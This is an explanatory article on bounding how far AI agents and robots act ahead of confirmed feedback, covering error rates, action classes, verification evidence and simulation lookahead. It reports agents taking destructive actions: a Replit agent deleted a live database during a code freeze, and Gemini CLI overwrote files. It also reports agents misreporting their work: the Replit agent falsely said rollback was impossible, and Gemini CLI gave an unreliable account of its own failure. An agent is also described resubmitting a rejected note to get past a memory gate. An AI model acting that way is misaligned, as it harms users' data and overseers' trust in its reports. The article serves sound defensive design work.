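# Limiting how far an AI system's plans run ahead of verified feedback

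## Why systems act before feedback arrives, and how the gap is measured

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and AI agents, in which a language model operates software, writes code or browses the web. Such a system always acts on slightly outdated information about its surroundings. An earlier action may have failed, or another person or program may have changed something since the system last checked. Designers therefore limit how far a system may plan and act before it checks again. Their methods come from parallel simulation, databases, robotics and, most recently, work on language-model agents.

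### The loop of observing, planning, acting and confirming

Most autonomous systems repeat a cycle of observing their surroundings, planning one or more actions, carrying them out, and checking whether they had the intended effect. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed this cycle in Agent S2, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer. At each step, Agent S2 takes a screenshot and sends it and the task history to a large language model, which plans the next action. A smaller vision model turns the plan into screen coordinates, and the agent clicks or types. The agent then calls the large model again to check from a new screenshot whether the action worked.

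That last call adds to the confirmed state, which is the part of the external world's condition that a stated method has checked, as of a stated time. For example, a folder listing from 10:00 confirms only which file names existed at 10:00, not what the files contained or what was in the folder at 10:05.

Confirming after every action is slow. In tests by Abhyankar and colleagues, planning took about 53% of Agent S2's time and the confirming call about 34%, while screenshots and actions together took little more than 3%. One task, creating a user account with access to a single folder, took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. Later steps took longer than early ones because each prompt carried the history of all earlier steps. The agents ran on models from 2025, so the absolute times will have changed. The proportions are more informative because they show that interpreting a screenshot takes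 far longer than capturing it. The researchers also marked groups of actions that an agent could correctly perform from the same screenshot, so that one round of planning and checking could cover the whole group.

When a person does the confirming, it takes that person's time. Fortune (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can set when it must ask permission, and that some programmers let it decide more on its own, partly to save time.

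A moving robot has a harder problem, because it needs a new command every few milliseconds whether or not its model has finished computing. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives figures for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. One such model is meant to produce a new command every 20 milliseconds but needs 46 milliseconds to process its input before it starts generating any movement. A larger model still took 321 milliseconds after other researchers had optimised it for speed, which is 16 whole control steps at that rate. If the robot stops to wait, it pauses visibly between movements, and the pauses change its dynamics from those in its training data. Many robots therefore generate a "chunk" of several actions from one observation and carry out part of it before using a new one.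 The drawback, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), is that if something bumps the arm in the middle of a chunk, only the low-level motor controllers respond, and they hold the old commanded positions even if those are no longer appropriate.

Even an agent that only plays a game may be unable to wait. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes environments that advance at fixed intervals and apply a default action, usually doing nothing, if the agent has not submitted one, so waiting is itself a move. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, measured the effect on a small language model playing Frogger and Snake. They trained one version in games that paused while it reasoned, then tested it in games that did not. At the fastest setting, where the game advanced after every 50 tokens (fragments of text) the model produced, this version earned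 at least 97% less reward than at the slowest.

The same researchers also tried feeding new observations into the model's reasoning as they arrived. In Snake, on the kinds of task the model had trained on, this raised the reward from 0.56 to 0.94 when the game advanced every 200 tokens. When the game advanced every 50 tokens, which left the model little time to use the new information, the reward rose only from 0.55 to 0.60.

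### A running example: archiving files

Suppose an agent must archive 50 reports. It issues 52 commands: one to create a folder called "archive", 50 to copy the reports there one at a time, and one to delete all the originals. It never checks that the folder exists.

Suppose the first command fails. Many copy commands treat an unknown destination as the name of a new file. The first copy therefore creates a file called "archive" that contains report 1, the second overwrites it with report 2, and so on. None of the 50 copies produces an error message. When the agent deletes the originals, only the last report survives.

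The agent had lost nothing before the final command. Checking the folder before the deletion would have taken one extra command and exposed the problem. The absence of errors from the 50 copy commands was no substitute for this check, because each command had succeeded at something other than what the plan required.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records a similar case from July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that Google's coding agent Gemini CLI failed to create a directory, carried on as if the directory existed, and overwrote all but one of the files it was moving. The database presents his account as an allegation.

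### Four measures of the gap

The gap is the distance between what a system has planned or done and the last confirmed state of the world. Designers can measure it in steps (actions since the last confirmation) or in elapsed time (the age of the last observation). They can estimate uncertainty, either as the probability that the system's record of the world is wrong or as the range of states the world could be in. They can also count unconfirmed effects, which are changes outside the system whose results have not yet been checked.

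These measures often come apart, as some invented cases show.

| Situation since the last check | Steps | Elapsed time | Uncertainty | Unconfirmed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes 200 edits to a private scratch copy | 200 | 2 seconds | Low | None |
| An agent does nothing while colleagues edit a shared folder | 0 | 1 hour | High | None |
| An agent deletes a folder tree with one familiar command | 1 | 1 second | Low | 10,000 deletions |
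| An agent sends one payment request and the connection drops | 1 | 5 seconds | High | 1 payment |

A rule such as "observe at least every ten steps" would allow the deletion of 10,000 files, and so would a one-second limit. A strict cap on unconfirmed effects would not stop the idle agent in the second row from basing its next plan on hour-old information about the folder.

Even steps and time convert into each other only under fixed conditions. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that needs 100 milliseconds to compute a chunk and then performs one action every 20 milliseconds. The first action relies on an observation 100 milliseconds old, the second on one 120 milliseconds old, and the 25th on one 580 milliseconds old. If a slow network raises the computing time to 300 milliseconds, the same limit of 25 steps allows the observation to be 780 milliseconds old. The robot still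 moves 50 times a second, so a high rate of action is little evidence that its information is recent.

A large system may rely on observations of different ages, so a limit on elapsed time has to be defined for a particular observation. *Retriever* (2026), for example, models a robot as modules that observe, compute and act at different rates, and its designers have to specify which past values each module may use.

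### How errors accumulate over unconfirmed steps

The simplest estimate of the risk assumes that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single failure ruins the task. The chance that all n steps succeed is then pⁿ. For 50 steps at 99% reliability, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.60. Ten steps at 95% reliability also give about 0.60.

A designer can solve the formula for n to get a step limit. The largest n that keeps the chance of success at or above a target T is ln(T)/ln(p), rounded down. For a target of 90%, steps that are 99% reliable allow a run of 10, and steps that are 99.9% reliable allow 105.

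Researchers disagree about how real agents depart from the independence assumption. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) argued that a constant failure rate roughly fitted results from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. If the rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds.

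But the average failure rate across many tasks can fall even when no single task's rate does. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average failure rate at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the remaining attempts are mainly at easy tasks and the average is about 2.2%. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves more generally that the curves in question fit both constant failure rates that differ between tasks and rising rates. Zhao's own method compares repeated runs of the same task. For five leading models in METR's earlier data release, the result counts against a constant or falling rate, but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the later release, the result depends on how METR obtained its human completion times.

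Experiments that score each step also suggest that failure rates rise as a run continues. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their context already contained their own errors, although letting them reason before answering reduced the effect. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. In one of Mittal's tasks, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting each one in turn. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of attempts with 8 steps. For 16 steps, the independence formula would predict 0.87², or about 76%, but the measured rate was 13%. These were artificial tasks and older models, so the numbers do not carry over to current agents, but they show that extrapolating from short runs can greatly overestimate success on longer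 ones.

The formula also leaves out correction, which is the main reason to seek feedback. Suppose that, in the earlier example of ten steps with a 95% success rate, a check after each step catches every failure and allows one retry. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, and the whole run succeeds with probability 0.975 instead of 0.60. If the check catches only 80% of failures, the run succeeds about 89% of the time. Both figures assume that a failed step leaves things as they were so that it can be retried, which isn't true of a mistaken deletion.

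Agents also differ in how well they use feedback. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that newer models adapted to their mistakes, while an older one tended to repeat the failed action. The newer models still struggled in environments without clear feedback loops.

### Two meanings of "lookahead"

Researchers use the word "lookahead" for two different things. In parallel simulation, where several processes simulate parts of one world, lookahead is a guaranteed minimum delay before new information can affect a process. *Enabling Cross-Event Optimization in Discrete-Event Simulation Through Compile-Time Event Batching* (2018) defines it as the minimum time between when the simulation creates an event and when the event takes effect. *Grid Checkpointing* (2026) explains that this guarantee lets the process whose clock is furthest behind safely handle every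 event that falls within that delay.

In work on language-model agents, "lookahead" usually refers to prediction. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) uses "shallow lookahead" for methods in which an agent proposes several actions, simulates the immediate result of each, and picks the best. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) calls its method "adaptive lookahead" because it varies how many steps the agent simulates. This kind of prediction requires extra model calls. The planner in *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) makes one call to propose candidate actions, one to simulate each candidate, and one to choose, so with five candidates it makes seven calls per step, where an ordinary agent makes one.

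A system can proceed without checking if it has a guarantee, but not if it has only a prediction. If a supplier can never deliver in under two days, a warehouse manager knows that an order placed now cannot change today's stock. A forecast of stock levels for the next two weeks covers a longer period, but it can be wrong on the first day, and forecasts generally become less accurate the further ahead they look.

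From here on, "lookahead" means only the guaranteed delay. Prediction depth is the number of future steps a system predicts. The planning horizon is how far ahead a plan extends. *Planning Horizon*, a section of a standard AI textbook, describes it as how far the agent "looks into the future". The execution horizon is the number of planned steps the system carries out before it observes and plans again. In the robots that Black and colleagues discuss, it is often about half the length of the chunk of planned actions. An agent might simulate 5 steps, write a 20-step plan and carry out 10 of those steps before observing again, but its lookahead is still zero if other people can change its files at any moment.

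### Waiting, limiting and undoing

A designer can make the system wait for confirmation, limit how far it runs without confirmation, or prepare to undo work that turns out to be wrong. The usual advice to "keep a human in the loop" covers only the first option, and an agent that waits at every step loses most of its usefulness.

It makes sense to decide first which actions must wait. These are the actions that commit an effect, meaning they make it durable or visible outside the system, where it can't be undone automatically. A guaranteed lookahead can shorten the wait, because the system may safely proceed as far as the guarantee reaches. The designer then sets limits for the remaining actions, using whichever of the four measures fits the possible harm. The designer plans recovery last, using checkpoints, which are saved states, and rollback, which restores a checkpoint and discards what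 followed. Recovery comes last because restoring a saved state can't undo an action that should have waited, such as sending an email.

*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar loop for language-model agents. The agent simulates a few steps, takes a single action, compares the observed result with its prediction, and plans again. The paper leaves a working version and a benchmark to future work.

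In the archiving example, the agent would delete the originals only after confirming that all 50 reports were in the new folder with their contents intact. It could copy the files without pausing after each one, but a check after the first copy would help, since that is enough to reveal a missing folder. A backup of the original directory, made before the first command, would allow recovery from any errors those checks missed.

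## Sorting actions and deciding what counts as confirmation

To decide which actions must wait, a designer has to determine whether anyone can undo each action and what evidence would show that it worked. An error about either undermines every limit set later. A rule such as "check after every ten steps" assumes that the system can recover from ten bad steps and that the check would detect them.

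### Four classes of action

The designer should start by listing the actions the system can take rather than its tools, because one tool can do very different things. A command line can read a file, overwrite it or erase a disk. In a Hacker News thread that frontpage republished, a programmer reported that Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, deleted a whole source file when asked to remove one function from it. If the designer cannot replace a broad tool with narrower ones, the tool should get the class of the most harmful command it accepts.

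Three questions then sort the list. The designer asks them in order about each action and stops at the first yes.

1. Does the action leave the outside world unchanged, cost nothing and reveal nothing? Then it is a read, such as listing a folder.
2. Can the system restore the earlier state in full, by a method that someone has tested? Then it is a reversible write, such as an edit to a file under version control.
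3. Can a later action offset the effect well enough for the people it touches? Then it is open to compensation, such as a hotel booking that the guest can cancel for a fee.

An action is irreversible if it is not a read, a reversible write, or an action whose effects can be compensated for later. The designer should also treat an action with unknown effects as irreversible. Reads and reversible writes can usually run ahead of confirmation. Irreversible and compensable actions commit an effect outside the system, so they may need to wait for it.

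An action's class can change over time. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each tool a fixed label, either reversible or irreversible, and classes refunds and outgoing email as irreversible. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed label cannot represent a refund that becomes final only when it settles. A more careful list would have separate entries for a refund before and after settlement.

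### Borderline cases

A $2 database query leaves the data unchanged but spends money. If the provider refunds mistaken queries, the query can be compensated for; otherwise it is irreversible. It would still be absurd to have a person approve each query, because the class describes whether the harm can be undone, not how large it is. For small repeated costs, a spending cap works better than waiting for approval. An agent stuck in a loop could spend $1,000 on 500 queries, but a $20 cap would stop it after ten.

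Other reads disclose information. If an agent preparing a confidential takeover looks up the target company in an outside service, the service's operator may learn of the interest. That disclosure can't be undone, so the query is irreversible even if it is free. The same query on a local copy of the data is an ordinary read.

Deleting a backed-up file is a reversible write if the backup is complete, the deletion cannot reach it, and someone has successfully restored from it. In *agent deletes user's .git*, the GitHub user kingarrrt reported that the coding agent Gemini CLI "backed up" a folder of version history by renaming it. There was still only one copy, so the folder had not been backed up. The user said that only file system snapshots prevented a serious loss. A backup's age also matters, because a deletion at 17:00 can destroy a day's work if backups run at midnight.

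Moving and renaming files belong among the reversible writes only when the command cannot overwrite an existing file. A file can normally be renamed back, but if two files receive the same name, one can overwrite the other. A user's post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, describes an agent's script that overwrote files during what should have been a simple rename. The user looked for a local snapshot and found none.

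An email draft is a reversible write. Once the email is sent, a correction may adequately compensate for a wrong meeting time, but not for a medical record sent to a stranger. An agent may not reliably tell these cases apart, so it is safer to class all outgoing email as irreversible. An outbox that holds messages for 30 seconds keeps them reversible for that long, but the delay only helps if a person or program checks each message before it goes out.

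### Ranking the evidence that an action worked

Evidence is stronger the less it depends on the process that may have failed. By that standard, the types of evidence from weakest to strongest are the model's own statement, a tool's success message, a fresh read of the state, and an independent check of the outcome.

A model can write "all files moved" without having received any information about where the files are. Its statements about failure are no more reliable. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, July 2025) reported that a Replit agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to *Remediation* (Vanlightly), the agent then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data. If he had accepted the agent's statement as confirmation,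 he would have given up on data that still existed.

A tool's success message comes from the program that did the work, so it does not rely on the model's account. But it confirms only the operation the program performed, which may not be the one the plan needed, as with the 50 copy commands in the archiving example. The message may also cover only part of the job. For example, a mail server's success message confirms that the server accepted an email for delivery, but the email may not have been delivered.

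Anuraag Gupta's loss of files to Gemini CLI may have been a failure of this sort, although the details are disputed. He had asked the agent to move the contents of its working folder to a new folder, which the agent tried to create one level up. The agent's final message, quoted in the thread on frontpage, blamed the loss on a folder-creation command that had "likely failed silently" and moves that it had "misinterpreted as successful". This is again a model's own statement, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

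Gupta blamed overwriting in his analysis, but he wrote it with the help of AI and said he knew almost nothing about the Windows command involved. Several programmers in the thread disagreed with his analysis. One wrote that Windows stops with an error when a command tries to move many files into a single file. Another pointed out that overwriting would have left one file under the intended folder's name, and the command output listed no such file. The thread did not settle how the files disappeared. The AI Incident Database links to what is purportedly the full transcript.

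The agent's message also said that security settings prevented it from searching outside its project folder, yet its move commands had pointed outside that folder. If that was accurate, the agent could attempt changes where it could not check the results. An agent with permission to write somewhere also needs permission to read there, or it will have to rely on success messages.

A fresh read is a separate query made after the action, such as listing the destination folder. It would reveal a missing folder, but it can repeat the mistake that made the action go wrong. If the agent is wrong about which folder it is in, it may copy files to the wrong place and then find them there. The read may return an old cached copy, and it covers only what was queried. A folder listing can show 50 correct names even if all 50 files are empty. The state can also change after the read, so the agent needs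 a check at the moment of action.

An independent check tests the outcome using a method that shares as little as possible with the original action. In the archiving example, a separate program could compute a checksum for each report before the agent starts. A checksum is a short code derived from a file's contents, and in practice different contents produce different checksums. The program would then compute checksums for the copies and compare the two lists.

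Adding more checks helps little if they miss the same failures. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1%. But if a shared cause, such as a wrong folder name that both checks use, hides 5% of failures from both, and their remaining misses are unrelated, together they miss about 5.3%. A second language model reading the same transcript adds limited assurance for the same reason. If the transcript omits an error message, neither model receives it.

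Even a fully independent check can only test requirements that somebody wrote down. If the reports' modification dates matter but nobody specified them, a checksum comparison will pass even if copying changed every date.

### Failures between agents and their tools

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied how such errors arise in practice. They collected 142 failed runs from five benchmarks, in which agents handled airline bookings, shop orders, files, customer records and medical records. The agents used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, all OpenAI models from 2025. For each run, the researchers marked only the first piece of work that went wrong, so that one early error would not count several times.

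Some agents lost track of which folder they were in and ran file commands in the wrong place. This accounted for 23% of the file-system failures with GPT-4.1, 29% with GPT-4.1 mini and 10% with o3. In the medical tasks, agents often mistook a partial list of a patient's records for the whole history. Each call had succeeded and returned genuine records, but the tool returned only some of the records by default.

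Song and colleagues responded by changing the tools' replies rather than the agents. When an agent changed folders, the reply now gave the new location and its contents. A reply with medical records could give the total number of records and how many the agent had retrieved so far. With GPT-4.1, on the tasks the researchers had used to design the changes, errors about the current folder fell from three to one. Failures to find the necessary medical records fell from ten to none, but four medical runs now exceeded their length limits because the additional records added text. The cost of the medical tasks rose by 29% to 33%.

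Across all five benchmarks, success rates rose by an average of 11.8% on the tasks used for the design and 7.0% on tasks held back for testing. The package also included other changes, such as tools that sorted results or did calculations for the agent, so better confirmation can account for only part of the gains.

Better information would not have prevented most of the other failures. In nearly all the benchmarks, agents more often misused information they had than failed to obtain it. One agent was told to create a file with specified contents but wrote its own version of the text instead. A success message and a folder listing would both have looked fine, and only comparing the file with the user's request would have exposed the error.

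### Blocking irreversible calls with MemTX

Agents also act on notes that they or other agents saved earlier. A note may have been based on weak evidence from the start, and agents that use it later may not know this. Li and colleagues' system, MemTX, sits between agents and their shared memory and holds back irreversible actions while notes are unsettled.

Suppose that a customer-support agent looks up order 841 and notes that the buyer is eligible for a refund. The note begins as "tentative". To become an accepted belief, it must pass four checks:

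- The agent's stated confidence is at least 0.6, or the source has an authority rating of at least 0.9.
- The note's period of validity includes the present.
- The note survives a comparison with any conflicting record.
- The note does not derive from a record that someone is withdrawing.

Li and colleagues call this acceptance "committing" a belief. This happens inside the system's memory, whereas committing an effect changes the outside world.

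Before any irreversible call, MemTX checks for tentative notes that the agent could not see when it began the current piece of work. If it finds one, even one the agent has just written, it blocks the call and returns the reason. The refund therefore has to wait until the eligibility note is accepted or discarded. Reversible calls go ahead without this check. As the researchers state the rule, it applies whether or not the tentative note is related to the action, so a tentative note about another order could delay this refund too.

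Work labelled as having outside effects must pass a stricter form of the gate, which also requires at least one record with a higher status, "action-safe". That record need not concern the action either. Both forms check only the status of records, not the outside world, so a false reply from a highly trusted tool can pass all the checks.

The researchers tested MemTX and eight other memory systems with five language models. They wrote 60 cases containing a trap, such as an outdated note or a corrupted tool result, and 30 controls in which the agent had to complete legitimate work, so a system that blocked everything would fail the controls. MemTX completed the most cases with four of the models. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX completed 75.6% and the best alternative completed 77.8%, a statistical tie.

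A separate test replayed the accepted notes in 24 simulated refund episodes and counted irreversible actions based on wrong values. MemTX produced none with any model, while the other systems produced them in 12.5% to 50% of episodes. But 24 episodes is a small sample, and they were not a random selection of real cases. Even if they had been, a true rate of up to about 12% would be compatible with zero in 24 at the 95% confidence level.

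Li and colleagues isolated the effect of MemTX's gate by adding only the gate to a rival system called Verified Concurrency. Harmful refund actions fell from 50% to 25% of episodes with four models and from 29% to 12.5% with the fifth. The gate therefore at least halved the harm, and the rest of MemTX's protection came from its other parts, such as the way it resolves conflicting notes.

Over-blocking was modest in these tests. MemTX allowed 93.3% to 97.8% of legitimate actions, depending on the model, compared with 91.1% to 97.8% across all nine systems. Collaborative Memory with added permission checks, which has no gate, allowed 91.1% to 94.4%. This suggests that the models themselves failed to take some of the legitimate actions.

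Those figures come from the weaker form of the gate. When the researchers applied the stricter form to all work, starting from a memory with no action-safe records, agents completed 13 to 17 fewer cases in a harder set of 56. When they applied it only to tasks whose instructions named an irreversible tool, agents completed at most four fewer of the original 90 cases. Once the stored records had become action-safe, the strict form made almost no difference with the four stronger models. An operator who adopts such a gate can therefore expect the most unnecessary blocking at the beginning.

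The harder cases also exposed a way around the checks. After MemTX correctly rejected an outdated note, the agent submitted it again in a new piece of work. The newer, conflicting record was already visible when that work began, so MemTX no longer classed the old note as late. With three of the five models, this defeated the protection against outdated notes in all nine systems. A refusal therefore has to stay in force when the agent retries.

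### Sorting the archiving example

The archiving agent copies the reports before it deletes anything, so its plan consists mostly of reversible writes, with a single deletion at the end. If it had used 50 "move" commands instead, each would have removed an original, so all 50 steps would have been potentially destructive.

When the agent needs evidence depends on the class of action. It can check a reversible write afterwards, because it can still undo the step. For an irreversible action, the important check comes beforehand and covers the conditions that make the action safe. The deletion would be reversible as long as a tested backup exists, but the table lists it as irreversible because comparing 50 files is quicker than restoring them. The email in the last row is an addition to the original task, and the limits are illustrative.

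| Action | Class | Required confirmation | Permitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the 50 originals and their checksums | Read | The list has 50 entries | Valid until the deletion, if nobody else can edit the reports |
| Back up the originals where the agent cannot delete them | Reversible write | All 50 checksums match, and a trial restore works | None: copying waits |
| Create the "archive" folder | Reversible write | A fresh read shows that "archive" exists and is a folder | One step: the first copy |
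| Copy report 1, with overwriting disabled | Reversible write | A fresh read finds report 1 inside "archive" | None: the second copy waits |
| Copy reports 2 to 50, with overwriting disabled | Reversible write | A fresh read finds all 50 names inside "archive" | 49 copies or two minutes, whichever comes first |
| Delete the originals | Irreversible | Beforehand, a separate program matches all 50 copies to the original checksums | No unconfirmed copies, and a comparison less than ten seconds old |
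| Email colleagues the new location | Irreversible | Beforehand, a person approves the recipients and opens the link | No unconfirmed copies or deletions |

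## Acting only as far as a guarantee reaches

An autonomous system can skip some of its checks if it knows that nothing new can affect its actions before a certain time. In the late 1970s, researchers in parallel simulation began working out how to calculate that time. Outside simulation, the guarantee has to come from something that actually restricts change, such as an agreement with a file server or a pedestrian's maximum speed.

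### Simulating one world on several processors

A discrete-event simulation represents a system, such as air traffic or a phone network, as a series of events. Each event has a timestamp, the simulated time at which it happens. The program keeps a list of pending events and repeatedly takes the earliest one, updates the simulated world and adds any further events that result. Its clock jumps from event to event, so if a plane lands at 10:00 and nothing else happens until 10:07, the program skips the time in between.

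One processor may be too slow for a large model or have too little memory. Parallel simulation therefore divides the model among several "logical processes", each with its own clock and event list. One process might simulate Rome's airport and another Paris's. When an event in one process affects another, the first sends the second a message with a timestamp. If a plane leaves Rome at 10:00 and lands in Paris at 12:00, the Rome process sends the Paris process a message with the timestamp 12:00.

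The clocks advance at different rates because some processes have more work than others. *Parallel Discrete Event Simulation with Erlang* (Toscano, D'Angelo and Marzolla, 2012) gives an example of the errors this can cause. A process handles an event at time 7, advances its clock to 10 and sends a message to a neighbour. Then a message with the timestamp 8 arrives from a third process. The first process should have handled that message before advancing to 10, so the message it has already sent may be wrong.

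To prevent such errors, each process can handle all its events in timestamp order. Fujimoto (2003), in *Distributed Simulation Systems*, calls this rule the local causality constraint. If every process obeys it, the parallel run gives exactly the same results as a single processor handling all the events in order, except that events with identical timestamps need a tie-breaking rule. The constraint is stricter than necessary. Ferscha and Tripathi, in *Parallel and Distributed Simulation of Discrete Event Systems*, point out that two events in the same process may be unrelated, in which case their order doesn't matter.

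A process can't tell from its own event list what messages the others are about to send. If its next event is at time 10, a message for time 9 could still arrive. "Conservative" methods wait until no earlier message can arrive, while "optimistic" methods such as Time Warp process the event immediately and repair any errors afterwards. According to Fujimoto, simulators for training people typically did neither, because trainees can usually tolerate a few events out of order. Waiting for a guarantee is only worthwhile if the order of events affects something that matters.

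### The formal definition of lookahead

Conservative methods rely on lookahead. A process at simulated time T has a lookahead of L if it can guarantee that every message it sends from now on will have a timestamp of at least T + L, regardless of what messages it receives later.

Suppose the fastest flight from Rome to Paris takes two hours. Even a plane that takes off immediately can't land in Paris for two hours, so the Rome process has a lookahead of two hours towards Paris. Lookahead depends on the fastest way one process can affect the other, not on the average flight time. It doesn't depend on the current timetable either, because an incoming message could add an unscheduled flight. If the model also lets Rome's control tower phone Paris, the lookahead falls to zero.

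The minimum delay often comes from the system being simulated. For example, a machine that needs at least five minutes per part can't deliver a part less than five minutes after receiving the material. The program can also create lookahead by drawing random numbers early. In Ferscha and Tripathi's example, three machines alternate between running and maintenance, and a separate process simulates each activity. Each period has a random length and can be arbitrarily short, so the model has no fixed minimum delay. But the maintenance process can draw its next few durations in advance. One machine is due back at time 0.51, and the next two durations on the list are 0.39 and 0.42, so no machine can return before 0.39. The other process can safely handle the two machines due to stop running at 0.17 and 0.37.

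Nobody can sample real-world delays in advance, so a robot or software agent can't use this trick and needs a true minimum for those delays instead.

### The Chandy-Misra-Bryant algorithm

K. Mani Chandy, Jayadev Misra and Randal Bryant developed the classic conservative method in the late 1970s. Each process keeps a separate queue for every process that can send it messages. Because messages arrive in timestamp order, each queue has a "channel clock" below which nothing more can arrive. It equals the timestamp of the message at the front of the queue, or of the last message received if the queue is empty. The process then repeats these steps:

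1. It takes the smallest channel clock as its horizon.
2. It finds the earliest event, either on its own list or at the front of a queue. If that event lies beyond the horizon, the process waits for a message that moves the horizon.
3. Otherwise it advances its clock to the event's timestamp, updates its state, and sends any messages that result.
4. To each process for which it has no message, it sends a null message with a timestamp equal to its clock plus its lookahead.

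A null message contains no event, only a guarantee that the sender will send nothing with an earlier timestamp. Without null messages, a receiver could not determine whether a quiet sender has nothing to report or may be behind. Processes could then wait for one another in a circle forever, which is one form of deadlock. In an example from Ferscha and Tripathi, a process at time 19 can send null messages that let its neighbours advance to 19. If its next event is certain to take at least 3 time units, it can timestamp the null messages 22 instead.

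Now suppose process B receives messages from A and C. A's clock is at 10, and anything that happens in A takes at least 3 units to affect B. C's clock is at 8, and its minimum delay is 6. The null messages from A and C therefore have the timestamps 13 and 14, and B may process only events earlier than

min(10 + 3, 8 + 6) = min(13, 14) = 13.

If B has events at 11, 12 and 13.5, it processes the first two and holds the third. An event at exactly 13 could tie with a message from A, and algorithms differ in how they treat ties. C's clock is further behind than A's, but A sets the limit because it can affect B sooner.

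B also gives guarantees to others. It has handled everything before 13, so its next action will happen at 13 or later. If its effects take at least 2 units to reach A, B can send A a null message for time 15. Suppose A has no events of its own before then and receives messages only from B. A can then advance to 15 and send B a null message for 18. B's limit is now min(18, 14) = 14, set by C, so B can process the event at 13.5.

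That exchange raised A's guarantee by 5 units, from 13 to 18, which is the sum of the two minimum delays. If both delays were zero, the null messages would go back and forth without raising anything. The algorithm therefore requires at least one non-zero delay in every loop of processes. It also rests on several other assumptions:

- Each process has a complete list of the processes that can send it messages, and the list doesn't change during the run.
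- Each sender issues its messages in timestamp order, and the network delivers all of them in that order.
- Every stated minimum delay is a true minimum.

The person who writes the model has to supply the minimum delays, because the simulator can't work them out. As Toscano and colleagues note, generating null messages takes knowledge of the model. An incomplete list of senders is just as serious as a wrong delay. If a fourth process D can send B a message for time 11, but B's list of senders omits D, the calculation above still gives 13, which is wrong.

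### Time windows and bounded lag

In the method above, each process works out its own limit from the messages it receives. The processes can instead calculate one limit together. Ferscha and Tripathi describe this as a conservative time window, in which the processes alternate between identifying which events are safe and all processing their safe events at the same time. Each of these two phases ends with a barrier, where every process waits for the slowest.

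Fujimoto gives a way to calculate the limit. Each blocked process adds its lookahead to the time of its next event, and the smallest sum is the limit, unless a message still in transit has an earlier timestamp. Suppose three processes have their next events at 20, 22 and 25, with lookaheads of 4, 3 and 2. The sums are 24, 25 and 27, so every event before 24 is safe. The processes can handle the events at 20 and 22 at the same time, while the event at 25 waits for the next round. If a message with timestamp 21 were still in transit, only the event at 20 would be safe. To avoid missing such a message, the processes count the messages they have sent and received. Once all of them have reached the barrier and the two totals match, nothing is in transit.

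Checking every process against every other takes a lot of computation in a large model. Boris Lubachevsky's bounded lag method reduces the work by capping how far apart in simulated time the processes may be when they handle events concurrently. With a cap of three hours, the Rome process has to check only the airports that could affect it within three hours. It can ignore Sydney, because no plane from Sydney can reach Rome in that time. Ferscha and Tripathi report Lubachevsky's estimate that, with N processors, the average time to process an event grows only with the logarithm of N. The estimate assumes an idealised network and events that are reasonably spread out in space and time.

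The minimum delays are what make events safe, and the cap only limits how many of those delays the processes have to check. A window chosen without such delays, such as "never run more than ten minutes ahead", limits the damage from errors but doesn't prevent them, so it belongs with the optimistic methods.

Barriers slow a run because every process must wait for the slowest one. Suppose each process takes between one and three seconds per step, with every duration in that range equally likely. With many processes, almost every step includes one that takes close to three seconds, although the average is two. Waiting at every step then makes the run about 1.5 times as long. When durations are spread evenly over a range, this factor never exceeds 2. But durations can also be usually short and occasionally very long, as in an exponential distribution. For that distribution, the factor can grow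 with the logarithm of the number of processes, according to an analysis that Ferscha and Tripathi cite.

Simulators from different organisations can use the same principle. The US Department of Defense developed the High Level Architecture, a standard for connecting separate simulators through shared software. A simulator that needs messages in timestamp order requests an advance to time T, and the shared software grants it only when no message with an earlier timestamp can still arrive. Fujimoto describes two kinds of guarantee that simulators can give in return. One is an unconditional guarantee to send no message with a timestamp earlier than T, like the null messages above. The other holds only if the simulator receives no message with a timestamp earlier than T. A receiver can't rely on a single conditional guarantee, but the shared software can combine those of all the simulators,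 because if no simulator has an event before a certain time, none can trigger an earlier event in another.

Fujimoto advises using conservative methods if a model has good lookahead and the programmer can exploit it without much trouble, and considering optimistic methods otherwise. The choice is harder outside simulation because the real world, unlike a simulated one, keeps changing while a system waits. For example, an agent's colleagues keep editing files, and a car keeps moving.

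### Leases: an agreement that nothing will change

A lease is a right that expires at a set time. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed using them for workstations that keep local copies of files from a shared server. When the server sends a file, it also grants a lease on it, for example for ten seconds. During that time, the workstation can reuse its copy without checking whether it is current, because the server must get approval from every leaseholder before saving a new version. If a leaseholder has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits until that lease expires.

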